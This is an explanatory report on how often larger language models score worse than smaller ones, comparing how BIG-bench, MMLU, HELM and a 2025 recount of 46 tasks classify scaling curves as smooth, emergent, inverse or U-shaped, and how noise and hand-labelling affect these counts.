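# How often larger language models do worse: counting non-monotonic scaling across benchmark suites

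## Scaling curves, their shapes, and what counts as a reversal

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually release language models in families, whose members share a name and are built in broadly the same way but differ in size. Researchers test these models on benchmarks. A large benchmark, or suite, is a collection of tasks, such as high-school physics or unscrambling words. Some tasks have subtasks, and every task consists of individual questions. A scaling curve plots one family's score on one task against the scale of its models.

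Most scaling curves go up, and developers count on this when they pay for a model several times larger than their last. But some curves stay at the level of guessing, jump late, fall, or fall and then recover. Published figures for how often curves fall range from about 1% to more than half, largely because researchers count different things. The questions are therefore what share of tasks reverses (the reversal rate), how far to trust that figure, and what we can expect from it about models larger than those already tested.

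### Three ways to measure scale

The simplest horizontal axis is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter count doesn't reflect how much text a model was trained on, so many researchers prefer training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. A standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, which counts six operations for each of the N parameters on each of the D tokens of training text. By this formula, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs to train.

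For most families, plotting scores against parameters or training compute gives curves of similar shape, as Wei, Tay and colleagues noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), because compute grew roughly in line with parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla is an exception. It has a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's Gopher (70 billion against 280 billion) but took about the same compute to train, because it learned from four times as much text. Ranking models by parameters can also give a different order from ranking them by compute within a single family. The tables that Wei and colleagues compiled include two models from Google's LaMDA family, with 262 million and 453 million parameters, and the larger one had slightly less training compute. If the larger model scores lower on some task, the curve between the two falls when plotted against parameters and rises when plotted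 against compute.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) plots results against compute because compute tracks performance better. It also warns that comparing model families on this axis can mislead, since each family has its own ratio of parameters to training text.

The third axis is pretraining loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a large body of text. Lower loss is better, so this axis runs in the opposite direction from the other two. Loss is useful because it measures how much a model has learned, regardless of how it was trained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size, as long as the training text,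 the architecture and the method of splitting text into tokens stayed fixed.

The loss axis is harder to interpret across model families, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text. On a test of conversational question answering, one collection looked better when they measured loss on web text, and the other looked better when they measured it on program code.

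### Why loss falls smoothly and task scores need not

Pretraining loss is the best-behaved quantity in the field. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The form in common use today is

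L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters and the third is the cost of having too little text. Both costs can only shrink as N and D grow, so the formula has no room for a reversal. It is still a fit to data. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models, since the slope can differ from one regime to another.

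The smoothness of a scaling curve also depends on careful training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many training settings at each of several small model sizes and kept the best. They saw no scaling law with 4 settings per size and needed 256 to get an accurate one. A model family whose developers tuned some sizes better than others can therefore show bumps that have little to do with scale.

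The regularity seems to come mostly from averaging. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs. The loss on a typical token stays flat, drops over a short stretch, then levels off at a lower value. Different tokens drop at different points, so the average declines smoothly. This held whether they plotted loss against training time, amount of data or model size. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed a similar mechanism and tested it on a toy problem made of 500 subtasks. Their networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the overall loss followed a power law. The results in real language models were messier, with the loss on most tokens improving at several scales.

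Average loss can keep falling while the loss on some tokens rises, as long as the gains on other tokens outweigh those increases. The curves that Wang and colleagues fitted allow for this. An average score over many tasks can likewise improve while some of the tasks get worse. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives a formula that predicts such an average from loss, and leaves the prediction of single tasks to later work. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), some of the tasks within such averages improve steadily, some level off and some degrade.

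A score on a single task averages over less, and the task may reward something that training does not. In one task that McKenzie and colleagues describe, the model has to copy a sentence exactly, including a typing error. Small models usually copy the error. Larger models more often correct it, which is wrong for this task even though the correct spelling is more likely in ordinary text.

The usual scoring rule for multiple-choice questions takes the option with the highest probability and marks it right or wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a four-option question on which the model puts a probability of 0.4 on the right answer. The model scores 1 if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, but 0 if it is all on one of them. So a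 larger model can give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still score 0 where the smaller model scores 1.

### The shapes

The series below are invented. Each lists the accuracies of five models, from smallest to largest, on a task with four-option questions, where random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Shape | Accuracy (%) | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 31, 39, 48, 56, 65 | Rises steadily, with little scatter around the trend |
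| Flat | 25, 26, 24, 25, 26 | No model does better than chance |
| Emergent (or breakthrough) | 25, 25, 26, 43, 67 | Stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above it |
| Inverse | 52, 46, 41, 35, 28 | Falls across the whole tested range |
| U-shaped | 44, 35, 27, 38, 57 | Falls, then rises |
| Inverted-U | 33, 46, 58, 49, 37 | Rises, then falls |
| Trendless | 41, 36, 43, 38, 42 | No discernible relation to scale, even if above chance |

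The categories in the table can overlap. A task with scores of 25, 21 and 16 fits the definition of flat, because no model beats chance, and also the definition of inverse, because scores fall. Inverse is the more informative label, but a researcher who first checks whether any model beats chance will label the task flat.

The U-shape looks the strangest of these, but it has a plausible explanation. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, suggest that some tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, though they call this speculative. In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task, which leads them to wrong answers, and large models do the real task instead. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a physics question that fits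 this explanation. It asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Smaller models put an average probability of 0.29 on the answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 on the right one.

Definitions of "inverse scaling" vary between papers. McKenzie and colleagues use it to mean that task performance gets worse as training loss improves, which is close to the definition in the table. The 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues uses it for performance that increases and then decreases, which is an inverted U. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, applies the term to pairs of models in which the larger one scores lower. Rates of inverse scaling from these three papers therefore count different events.

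### Hard to predict, or worse?

Nobody could have predicted the 67 at the end of the emergent row from its first three numbers, 25, 25 and 26. Real tasks show the same pattern. On MMLU, a suite of four-option exam questions, Du and colleagues found that accuracy stayed around 25% until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. This is a serious problem for forecasting, but it is not evidence against building larger models, because a larger model never does worse on an emergent curve. Studies that group emergent and inverse curves under a heading such as "irregular" are measuring how often performance is hard to predict, so their totals are a poor guide to how often larger models do worse.

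This applies to the whole task's score. Wu and Lo found that when this score stays flat before a jump, easy questions can be getting worse while hard ones improve, or the other way round. Whether we find a decline can therefore depend on whether we score the whole task or group its questions by difficulty.

A dip is a measured fall in score from one model size to the next. The flat row contains one, from 26 to 24, but this is chance variation, since all five models are guessing. Dips happen easily on short tests. One task in BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, has only 32 questions, so changing one answer moves the score by about three points. Comparing every pair of models produces more of these chance falls. The flat row has ten pairs, and the larger model scores lower in three of them.

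A reversal is a fall in performance with scale, over part of the range, that is larger than noise explains. The U-shaped row loses 17 points over two steps, which is far outside sampling error on a task of a thousand questions. But a large fall isn't enough to establish a reversal, because a single badly trained model can cause one that has nothing to do with scale. The evidence is stronger if the fall continues over several sizes, and stronger still if other model families show it too. The trendless row is harder to classify. With enough questions, each of its dips could be a true difference between two models, but the row as a whole would still have no direction. *On the Limits of Scale* reports many subtasks with several peaks and valleys across sizes, and it isn't obvious how many of those should count as reversals.

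In this report, "bigger is better" means that a larger model does at least as well as a smaller one in the same family. Only a reversal contradicts this claim; flat curves, emergent curves, and dips caused by noise are compatible with it.

### One curve, several names

Suppose that a family has nine sizes and that their accuracies on some task are

40, 34, 28, 25, 24, 25, 33, 44, 55.

The curve across all nine models is U-shaped, but subsets of them suggest other shapes. A researcher with only the three smallest models would report inverse scaling. The curve is flat across the middle three and rises smoothly across the last three, while the last six scores (25, 24, 25, 33, 44, 55) look like a clear case of emergence. Someone who tested only the smallest and largest models would see a 15-point gain and miss the decline in between.

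A U-shaped curve can look inverse when the tested models cover too narrow a range. Wei, Kim and colleagues took eleven tasks that had looked inverse in earlier tests and added a model with about five times the training compute of any tested before. Six of the eleven became U-shaped. A narrow range can also hide a trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho saw no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, in one group of models because those models covered too small a range of loss. The trend was visible in a second group with a wider range.

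A rising curve may be the left half of an inverted U. McKenzie and colleagues report a task on which performance improved up to a certain scale and then got worse. A reversal rate therefore applies only to the range of model sizes tested. A suite can show no reversals in that range even if many of its curves turn just outside it.

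## Counts from BIG-bench, MMLU and HELM

Wei, Tay and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their scaling curves and found five, or 2.4%, on which larger models did worse. This share is near the bottom of the published range, and it is uncertain because they sorted the curves by eye and had no class for curves that fall and then recover. MMLU and HELM, also broad suites, provide less evidence of how often larger models do worse than their size suggests. The published list for MMLU records only which topics are emergent, and HELM's creators never sorted its tasks by shape.

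### What the suites contain

BIG-bench has the widest range of tasks, including arithmetic, Persian reading comprehension, Sudoku, finding checkmate in one move, and identifying films from strings of emojis. Each task has keywords, such as "common sense" or "multilingual". Some tasks are multiple-choice and scored by accuracy. In others, the model writes an answer, and the score depends on how closely it matches a reference answer. The BIG-bench curves that Wei and colleagues plotted use 2-shot prompting, in which two solved examples precede each question.

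MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is more uniform. It has 57 tests on topics from elementary mathematics to international law, in four categories: humanities, social science, STEM and other. Each topic can serve as a task with its own scaling curve.

HELM began as an attempt to test different organisations' models under the same conditions. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 tasks, which HELM calls "scenarios". The 16 core scenarios include question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis, and the other 26 test particular skills and risks. Accuracy is one of seven kinds of measurement. MMLU is a core scenario, but HELM uses only 5 of its 57 topics, according to *HELM Lite* (2023), in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the group that runs HELM, describes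 a later and simpler version. The project went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*).

### Sorting 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand

Wei and colleagues used three model families. Their tables list eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They also list 13 sizes of Google's LaMDA, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, and three of its PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. The largest PaLM took about eight times as much training compute as the largest GPT-3. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier.

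Whether a task is labelled emergent or smooth depends on what counts as "near-random" performance before the rise. Wei and colleagues set no numerical cut-off, arguing that any cut-off would involve the same subjective judgement. Two of them went through the tasks together and confidently agreed on every task they labelled emergent.

That is weaker than it may sound, because two people working together don't give independent judgements. Without a rate of disagreement between them, we can't guess how often a third person would pick another label. The statement also covers only the emergent label, not the tasks that get worse.

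Counting the tasks in their lists gives these totals:

| Label | Tasks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 58 | 27.6% |
| Emergent, first with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 11.9% |
| Emergent, first with PaLM | 42 | 20.0% |
| Flat | 45 | 21.4% |
| Above chance but unrelated to scale (trendless) | 27 | 12.9% |
| Worse with scale | 5 | 2.4% |
| Unclassifiable | 8 | 3.8% |

The two emergent rows total 67 tasks, or 31.9%. Of the eight unclassifiable tasks, three had too few questions and three had incomplete results. Another was an arithmetic task whose performance jumped as early as 1 billion parameters, which fitted none of the categories. The last was a text-generation task with a negative score that Wei and colleagues couldn't explain.

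Only 58 of the 210 curves rise smoothly, but most of the other 152 (72.4%) are emergent or flat. Five tasks are labeled inverse, the only label that contradicts the claim that larger models do better.

### How much the labels depend on the models

Jason Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the model at which each of the 67 tasks labelled emergent first rose above chance. It was the largest GPT-3 for 15 tasks, the largest LaMDA for 8 and the largest PaLM for 25. In these 48 cases, the label depends on a single model's score, at the last point of that family's curve. Such a curve can hardly show a reversal, because every earlier score is near chance and the family has no larger model that could do worse.

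The flat label depends just as much on the range. No model before PaLM beat chance on the 42 tasks that first emerged with PaLM, so without PaLM all 42 would have been labeled flat. The flat share would then have been 87 of 210 tasks, or 41.4%, and the emergent share 11.9%.

Wei and colleagues also describe a case from outside BIG-bench: Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 stayed at chance on it even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

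Some tasks are flat because their contributors were looking for things that language models couldn't do. Visual reasoning has the highest share of flat tasks of any keyword, at 8 of 13, and the models tested read only text. Keywords for long contexts, computer code and multi-step problems also have many flat tasks. The 21.4% therefore depends heavily on what contributors chose to submit and on what the models of 2022 could do.

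These models also differ in more than scale. PaLM 62B rose above chance on 14 tasks on which GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, even though it has fewer parameters than either and took less compute to train. On a plot of all three families for one of those tasks, the score would drop from PaLM 62B to the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models. That drop would come from comparing different families, so it wouldn't be a reversal. But it does show a difficulty with giving each task one label for three families, since a fall within one family can easily go unrecorded if the other two clearly rise.

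### Which tasks got worse

The five inverse tasks are bbq_lite, bias_from_probabilities, diverse_social_bias, movie_recommendation and unqover. All except movie_recommendation concern social bias, where the score may reward something other than skill at the task.

One of the five tasks that get worse, bbq_lite, closely resembles a task in the smooth class, bbq_lite_json. Judging by their names, these are two versions of one test (BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes), so the format or the scoring may have decided whether scores rose or fell with scale. The smooth class also has near-duplicates. Five of its 58 tasks are variants of "simple arithmetic", and counting those as one task lowers the smooth share slightly, from 27.6% to 26.2%. A single duplicate or changed label matters much more in the inverse class, because it has only five tasks and moving one in or out changes the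 reversal rate by a fifth.

The percentage of inverse tasks also depends on the denominator. Flat tasks provide little evidence about whether larger models do worse, because no model did better than guessing, and the unclassifiable tasks provide none. Excluding both groups leaves 157 tasks, and the five inverse tasks are 3.2% of them.

### U-shaped tasks among the trendless

The scheme has classes for curves that rise, jump, stay at chance or fall, but none for curves that fall and then rise. A task with such a U-shaped curve would probably have been counted among the 27 that beat chance but have no correlation with scale. For example, the invented scores 50, 35, 28, 35, 50 have exactly zero correlation with the order of model size, even though performance falls by 22 points and then recovers.

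This did happen. Wei, Kim and colleagues give three earlier examples of U-shaped scaling from BIG-bench, namely persian_idioms, identify_math_theorems and truthful_qa. All three are among the 27. Treating them as reversals raises the count from five to eight:

| Tasks counted as reversals | Share of all 210 | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 that get worse with scale | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Those 5 and the 3 reported U-shaped tasks | 3.8% | 5.1% |
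| Those 5 and all 27 trendless tasks | 15.2% | 20.4% |

The last row is almost certainly too high as an estimate, since a curve can rise and fall without any real reversal. But it isn't a strict upper bound, because a curve that somebody labelled smooth or emergent from its overall shape can still fall somewhere in the middle. I would give the middle row more weight than the first, but three examples in a paper whose aim was to find U-shapes are not a systematic search of the 27.

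TruthfulQA, the test behind truthful_qa, shows how unstable these labels are. It measures whether models answer truthfully, using questions chosen to catch out GPT-3. Wei, Tay and colleagues describe GPT-3 as no better than random on it at any size, which is flat scaling. They describe Gopher as random until its largest model, which scored more than 20 percentage points above chance, a pattern that counts as emergent scaling. Their sorting of BIG-bench puts truthful_qa with the trendless tasks, while Wei, Kim and colleagues call it U-shaped. These descriptions could all be right, because they cover different models and possibly different versions of the test, but a count that gives TruthfulQA one label leaves out most of what we know about it.

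### Two formulas for the shape of a curve

Formulas would at least remove the need to judge by eye. BIG-bench introduced two, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. Linearity (L) is meant to be high when the score rises steadily with model size, and breakthroughness (B) when it jumps.

Let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the scores of n models, from smallest to largest, and let dᵢ = yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ be the change from each model to the next. Both formulas start from the overall improvement,

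I = s × (highest score − lowest score)

where s is +1 if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does, and −1 if it belongs to a smaller one. Then

L = I / √(mean of the dᵢ²)

B = I / √(median of the dᵢ²)

L and B differ only in the denominator, where L uses the mean of the squared changes and B uses the median. One large jump raises the mean but hardly affects the median, so it lowers L and leaves B high.

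For example, four models might score 0.25, 0.26, 0.255 and 0.60. The changes between consecutive scores are 0.01, −0.005 and 0.345, and their squares are 0.0001, 0.000025 and 0.119025. The lowest score comes first and the highest last, so I = 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The mean of the squares is about 0.0397 and its square root is about 0.199, so L = 0.35/0.199 ≈ 1.76. The median of the squares is 0.0001 and its square root is 0.01, so B = 0.35/0.01 = 35.

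A second curve, with values 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60, also has I = 0.35, but its changes are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15. The root mean square of the changes is 0.119, so L ≈ 2.94. The square root of their median square is 0.10, so B = 3.5. The formulas separate the two curves well, giving the first ten times the breakthroughness of the second and clearly lower linearity.

They do much less well on some of the invented five-model curves from the table of shapes in the previous section:

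| Curve | Scores | L | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.31, 0.39, 0.48, 0.56, 0.65 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Emergent | 0.25, 0.25, 0.26, 0.43, 0.67 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| U-shaped | 0.44, 0.35, 0.27, 0.38, 0.57 | 2.40 | 2.99 |
| Inverted-U | 0.33, 0.46, 0.58, 0.49, 0.37 | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| Inverse | 0.52, 0.46, 0.41, 0.35, 0.28 | −3.97 | −4.00 |

The emergent curve has lower breakthroughness than the smooth one because its rise takes two of the four steps, which is enough to raise the median. The U-shaped and inverted-U curves both get positive values, even though one drops by 17 points and the other by 21. This is because the sign depends only on whether the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one. A positive value therefore doesn't rule out a reversal, although a negative value can identify a curve that falls overall.

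The values also depend on the number of models. L is at most the number of steps between models, and it reaches that limit only when the score changes by the same amount at every step. An L of 2.94 is close to the maximum of 3 for four models but far below the maximum of 12 for the 13 LaMDA models. Both formulas use only the order of the model sizes, so the step from GPT-3 13B to GPT-3 175B counts the same as the step from 6.7B to 13B.

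In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested Meta's OPT models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, looking for clear examples of linear and breakthrough scaling. They found that the two formulas weren't enough to identify the trends, so they also checked the curves by hand. They selected 12 linear tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks. Because these were chosen as clear examples, the counts don't estimate how common each shape is. On the six breakthrough tasks, scores jumped when plotted for the finished models but grew gradually during training.

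Another problem with classifying curves by formula is that most scaling curves contain only one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained models to count, using 250 random seeds at each size. A seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the training data. With the same data and training settings, some seeds produced a nearly straight line across sizes and others produced a sudden jump. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, but the results show that the boundary between the 58 smooth tasks and the 67 emergent ones could partly reflect luck in training.

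### MMLU: 51 emergent topics

Jason Wei lists 51 of the 57 MMLU topics (89.5%) as emergent for DeepMind's Chinchilla. Accuracy on seven of them, including anatomy and high-school statistics, rose above chance at 7 billion parameters. On the other 44, it did so only at 70 billion. The six topics he doesn't list are abstract algebra, college chemistry, college computer science, college mathematics, high-school mathematics and global facts. Wei doesn't say how accuracy on these six changes with model size.

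That share is almost three times the emergent share in BIG-bench, but I don't think it means that knowledge of exam topics is unusually prone to sudden jumps. Chinchilla has only four sizes in the tables of Wei, Tay and colleagues, and the largest is ten times the size of the next. They found that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla and Gopher models scored around 25% in all four of MMLU's categories. The largest models scored far higher, with the biggest gains in the humanities and social science and the smallest in STEM. For most topics, the data are therefore three scores near chance and one above it. We can't tell from these whether the rise between 7 and 70 billion parameters was sudden or gradual, or whether it included a dip.

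The 51 topics probably don't represent 51 separate jumps either. To do well on MMLU, a model has to know the subject and answer in the multiple-choice format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps mainly to the format. They reset the final layers of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times with different seeds and retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% because it failed to handle the format and the other scoring 25% or more. If Chinchilla's improvement had a similar cause, one new skill could have raised scores on most of the topics at once, and the list would count it dozens of times.

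The tallies also differ between sources. Wei, Tay and colleagues count 26 topics as emerging with Gopher 280B and 30 with Chinchilla 70B, while Jason Wei's list has 44 for Chinchilla 70B. The 26 and 30 add up to 56 only if no topic is in both groups, so they can't be reconciled with the figure of 51 without knowing which topics each group contains. Such differences are to be expected when "near-random" has no fixed threshold.

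We can't use the MMLU list to count reversals. Its purpose was to collect examples of emergence, so it has no inverse class, and a topic left out could have any other shape. We therefore can't infer a reversal rate of zero from the 51 emergent topics out of 57, or a rate of 10.5% from the remaining six.

### HELM: reliable within a family, chaotic across families

Liang and colleagues report that accuracy consistently improves with size within each model family. They compared every pair of models on every core scenario and calculated each model's win rate, the share of its comparisons in which it was more accurate. Within a family, such as OpenAI's or Cohere's, the larger model always had the higher win rate. On its face this is the strongest evidence for "bigger is better" in any of the three suites, but the win rate is an aggregate across scenarios.

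A larger model can have a higher win rate than its smaller sibling despite quite a few reversals. With 16 scenarios and 29 rivals, each model has 464 comparisons. Suppose the larger model beats five more rivals than the smaller one on each of ten scenarios, and three fewer on each of the other six. It gains 50 wins and loses 18, so its win rate is about 7 percentage points higher. But it is less accurate on 6 of the 16 scenarios, a reversal rate of 37.5% if noise doesn't explain the losses. The win counts in this example are invented, and I have no reason to think HELM's true reversal rate is that high, but it can't be worked out from win rates alone.

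Across families, Liang and colleagues call the relation between parameters and accuracy "very chaotic" and found no scenario on which size predicted accuracy well for all models. However, every model that won more than 55% of its comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters. Size mattered much less among the ten models that won this often. The two smallest, from Anthropic and Cohere with about 52 billion parameters each, ranked in the top five, while BLOOM and J1-Jumbo, with 176 and 178 billion, were near the bottom of the ten. YaLM, with 100 billion, won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons, possibly because much of its training text was in Russian.

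Loss on the Pile, a common text collection, was a poor predictor across model families too, partly because only some of the models had trained on it. Pooling HELM's models into one curve per scenario will therefore produce plenty of cases in which a larger model does worse, many of them due to differences in training.

One of HELM's plots can't show larger models doing worse. It shows accuracy against size for each core scenario, but each point is the accuracy of the best model up to that size, so the curves can only rise or stay level. The plot has jumps at around 12 and 50 billion parameters, which Liang and colleagues don't attribute to size alone. They trace the jumps to T0++ and Anthropic's model, both of which had further training on instructions or human feedback.

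HELM also has a result that resembles the inverse class in BIG-bench, but it varied more closely with accuracy than with model size. On BBQ, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions tended to match common social biases. One of the three, T0++, has only 11 billion parameters, so this isn't inverse scaling.

Liang and colleagues never sorted HELM's scenarios by the shape of their curves, so they published no reversal rate. One could be calculated from the per-scenario results and raw model answers they put online, which include at least three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21's J1. But the count would have to account for noise from the prompts. HELM places up to five solved examples before each question, and Liang and colleagues ran each test three times with different examples. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst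 run was below 3 points. Three of the four exceptions were the GPT-3 models ada (350 million parameters), curie (6.7 billion) and davinci (175 billion). On one version of NaturalQuestions, a test built from Google searches, davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 in its three runs. A smaller GPT-3 model that scored 0.5 would beat it in the first run and lose in the other two, so whether this scenario counted as a reversal could depend on which five examples were in the prompt.

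## The 2025 recount of 46 tasks

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues sorted 46 tasks by the shape of their scaling curves and judged that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably. The other 28 tasks, or 61%, include some that improved suddenly or noisily and some with no trend, so the 61% figure overstates how often larger models do worse.

### The models and the tasks

For this count, Lourie and colleagues reused the results of *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, by Samir Gadre and colleagues, instead of training models themselves. That paper's title is nearly the opposite of what Lourie and colleagues concluded.

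Gadre and colleagues had trained 104 models in six sizes, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text datasets (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). At the four smallest sizes they also varied the amount of training text, from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Two models of the same size could therefore have very different losses, so loss is a more natural horizontal axis here than size.

Only three of the 104 models have 6.9 billion parameters, one for each collection of text. The run that used the most compute trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, it took about 8 × 10^21 FLOPs, about a fortieth of what GPT-3 took. The count therefore covers models that were small even by 2020 standards.

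The 46 tasks come from LLM Foundry, an evaluation package from the company MosaicML. Fifteen are BIG-bench tasks, and the rest include law-school admission questions, trivia and reading comprehension. The tasks cover fewer than 46 separate skills because MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) each appear twice, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Thirteen tasks have fewer than 250 questions, and two of those have only 32.

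### Six classes, sorted by eye

Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, and sorted the plots into six classes. The last column of this table gives each class's nearest shape from the first section.

| Class | Informal definition | Nearest shape |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Performance rises, without too much variation around the trend | Smooth |
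| Inverse | Performance falls as loss improves | Inverse |
| Nonmonotonic | Performance switches between rising and falling | U-shaped, inverted-U, or several turns |
| Noisy | Performance rises but varies greatly around the trend | None |
| Trendless | Performance is flat, or too noisy to show a trend | Flat or trendless |
| Breakthrough | Performance starts flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | Emergent |

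Under these definitions, the rise and fall that their introduction calls inverse scaling is nonmonotonic.

They also fitted a curve to each task, using a formula that Gadre and colleagues had proposed for average error:

y = ε − k·exp(−γx)

Here y is the error rate, x is the validation loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. When loss is high, the last term is tiny and the error is close to ε. As loss falls, the term grows and the error drops. For the average over 17 tasks in models trained on C4, the fitted values were ε = 0.850, k = 2.08 and γ = 0.756, which give an average error of 75% at a loss of 4, 63% at a loss of 3 and 54% at a loss of 2.5. Plotting the error against exp(−γx) instead of x gives a straight line, which is why Lourie and colleagues call this kind of scaling linear.

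The slope of the curve is kγ·exp(−γx). Lourie and colleagues required k and γ to be non-negative, so the fitted error can never rise as loss falls. When a task's actual error does rise, the best available fit is roughly a flat line. They report R² for each fit, the share of variation in scores that the curve accounts for, but don't use it as a cut-off. R² wouldn't help find reversals anyway, because a steady decline and pure noise would both have an R² near zero.

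The breakthrough class depends on which formula one expects a curve to follow. An earlier version of the paper by Lourie and colleagues describes these tasks as better fitted by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. But Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a sigmoid as their standard formula for turning loss L into accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

If a is positive and accuracy rises as loss falls, the fitted k is negative. The sigmoid is the default shape in one paper but counts as irregular in another because it is hard to extrapolate, not because larger models do worse.

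### How many of the 28 tasks fall

Performance falls only in the inverse and nonmonotonic classes. Noisy and breakthrough tasks improve, and trendless tasks have no clear direction. Lourie and colleagues plot the 28 irregular tasks by class, but they state only the total in the text. Each of the five irregular classes has at least one task, so between 2 and 25 of the 46 tasks (4% to 54%) are inverse or nonmonotonic.

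Even an exact count of the tasks in these two classes wouldn't give a reversal rate, because the definition of "nonmonotonic" sets no minimum size for a fall, and a curve with a few dips could qualify. Two of the 46 tasks test how models interpret gendered pronouns, with 60 questions each and two answer options. If a model guesses, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is enough to produce many apparent changes of direction.

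The choice of text used to measure loss on the horizontal axis can also add scatter. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama follow the same curve when loss is measured on C4 text, but two separate curves when it is measured on program code. If the models were pooled on the second plot, the gap between the curves could be mistaken for noise.

So the 39% is best read as a figure about forecasting. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* cites the paper as evidence that task performance remains hard to predict. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which fits scaling laws directly to task accuracy, also cautions that accuracy doesn't always scale smoothly. The 39% is still higher than the share of smooth curves in the 210-task BIG-bench classification, which was 27.6%.

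### Sorting without a cut-off

Lourie and colleagues deliberately kept their definitions informal so that their conclusions wouldn't depend on one particular formula for a scaling law. They accept that researchers might disagree about particular examples, but reply that they might also disagree about formal criteria.

This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves out an advantage of a written cut-off, which is that other people can move it and see how much the result changes. The paper separates "predictable" from "noisy" tasks by the phrase "too much variation", without giving a number, and it reports no check of how often two people would sort the same plots the same way. Moving five tasks into the predictable class would raise its share to 50%, and moving five out would lower it to 28%. Predictable scaling would become the majority only if six tasks moved in, so the finding that it is a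 minority is more robust than the exact figure of 39%.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) selects tasks with a rule that anyone could apply. The rule keeps a task if accuracy at the largest amount of training is at least two percentage points above chance and Kendall's τ between the amount of training and accuracy is at least 0.50. Ignoring ties, Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in which the model with more training is more accurate, minus the share in which it is less accurate. Applied to eight models, the rule kept 17 of 22 tasks.

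The rule was meant to find tasks with a usable signal, and although it makes a count repeatable, it would detect reversals poorly. In an invented example, accuracy over the course of training is 30, 34, 38, 42, 46, 58, 54 and 50%. Of the 28 pairs, 25 are in the right order, so τ is 0.79 and the task passes easily, even though accuracy drops by eight points at the end.

### The same tasks with other models

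Judges can disagree about a task's curve, and the curve itself can change when another group trains the models and runs the test. Lourie and colleagues checked for such changes with DataDecide, a set of 1,050 models that Magnusson and colleagues built to study the choice of training text. The set has one model for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds.

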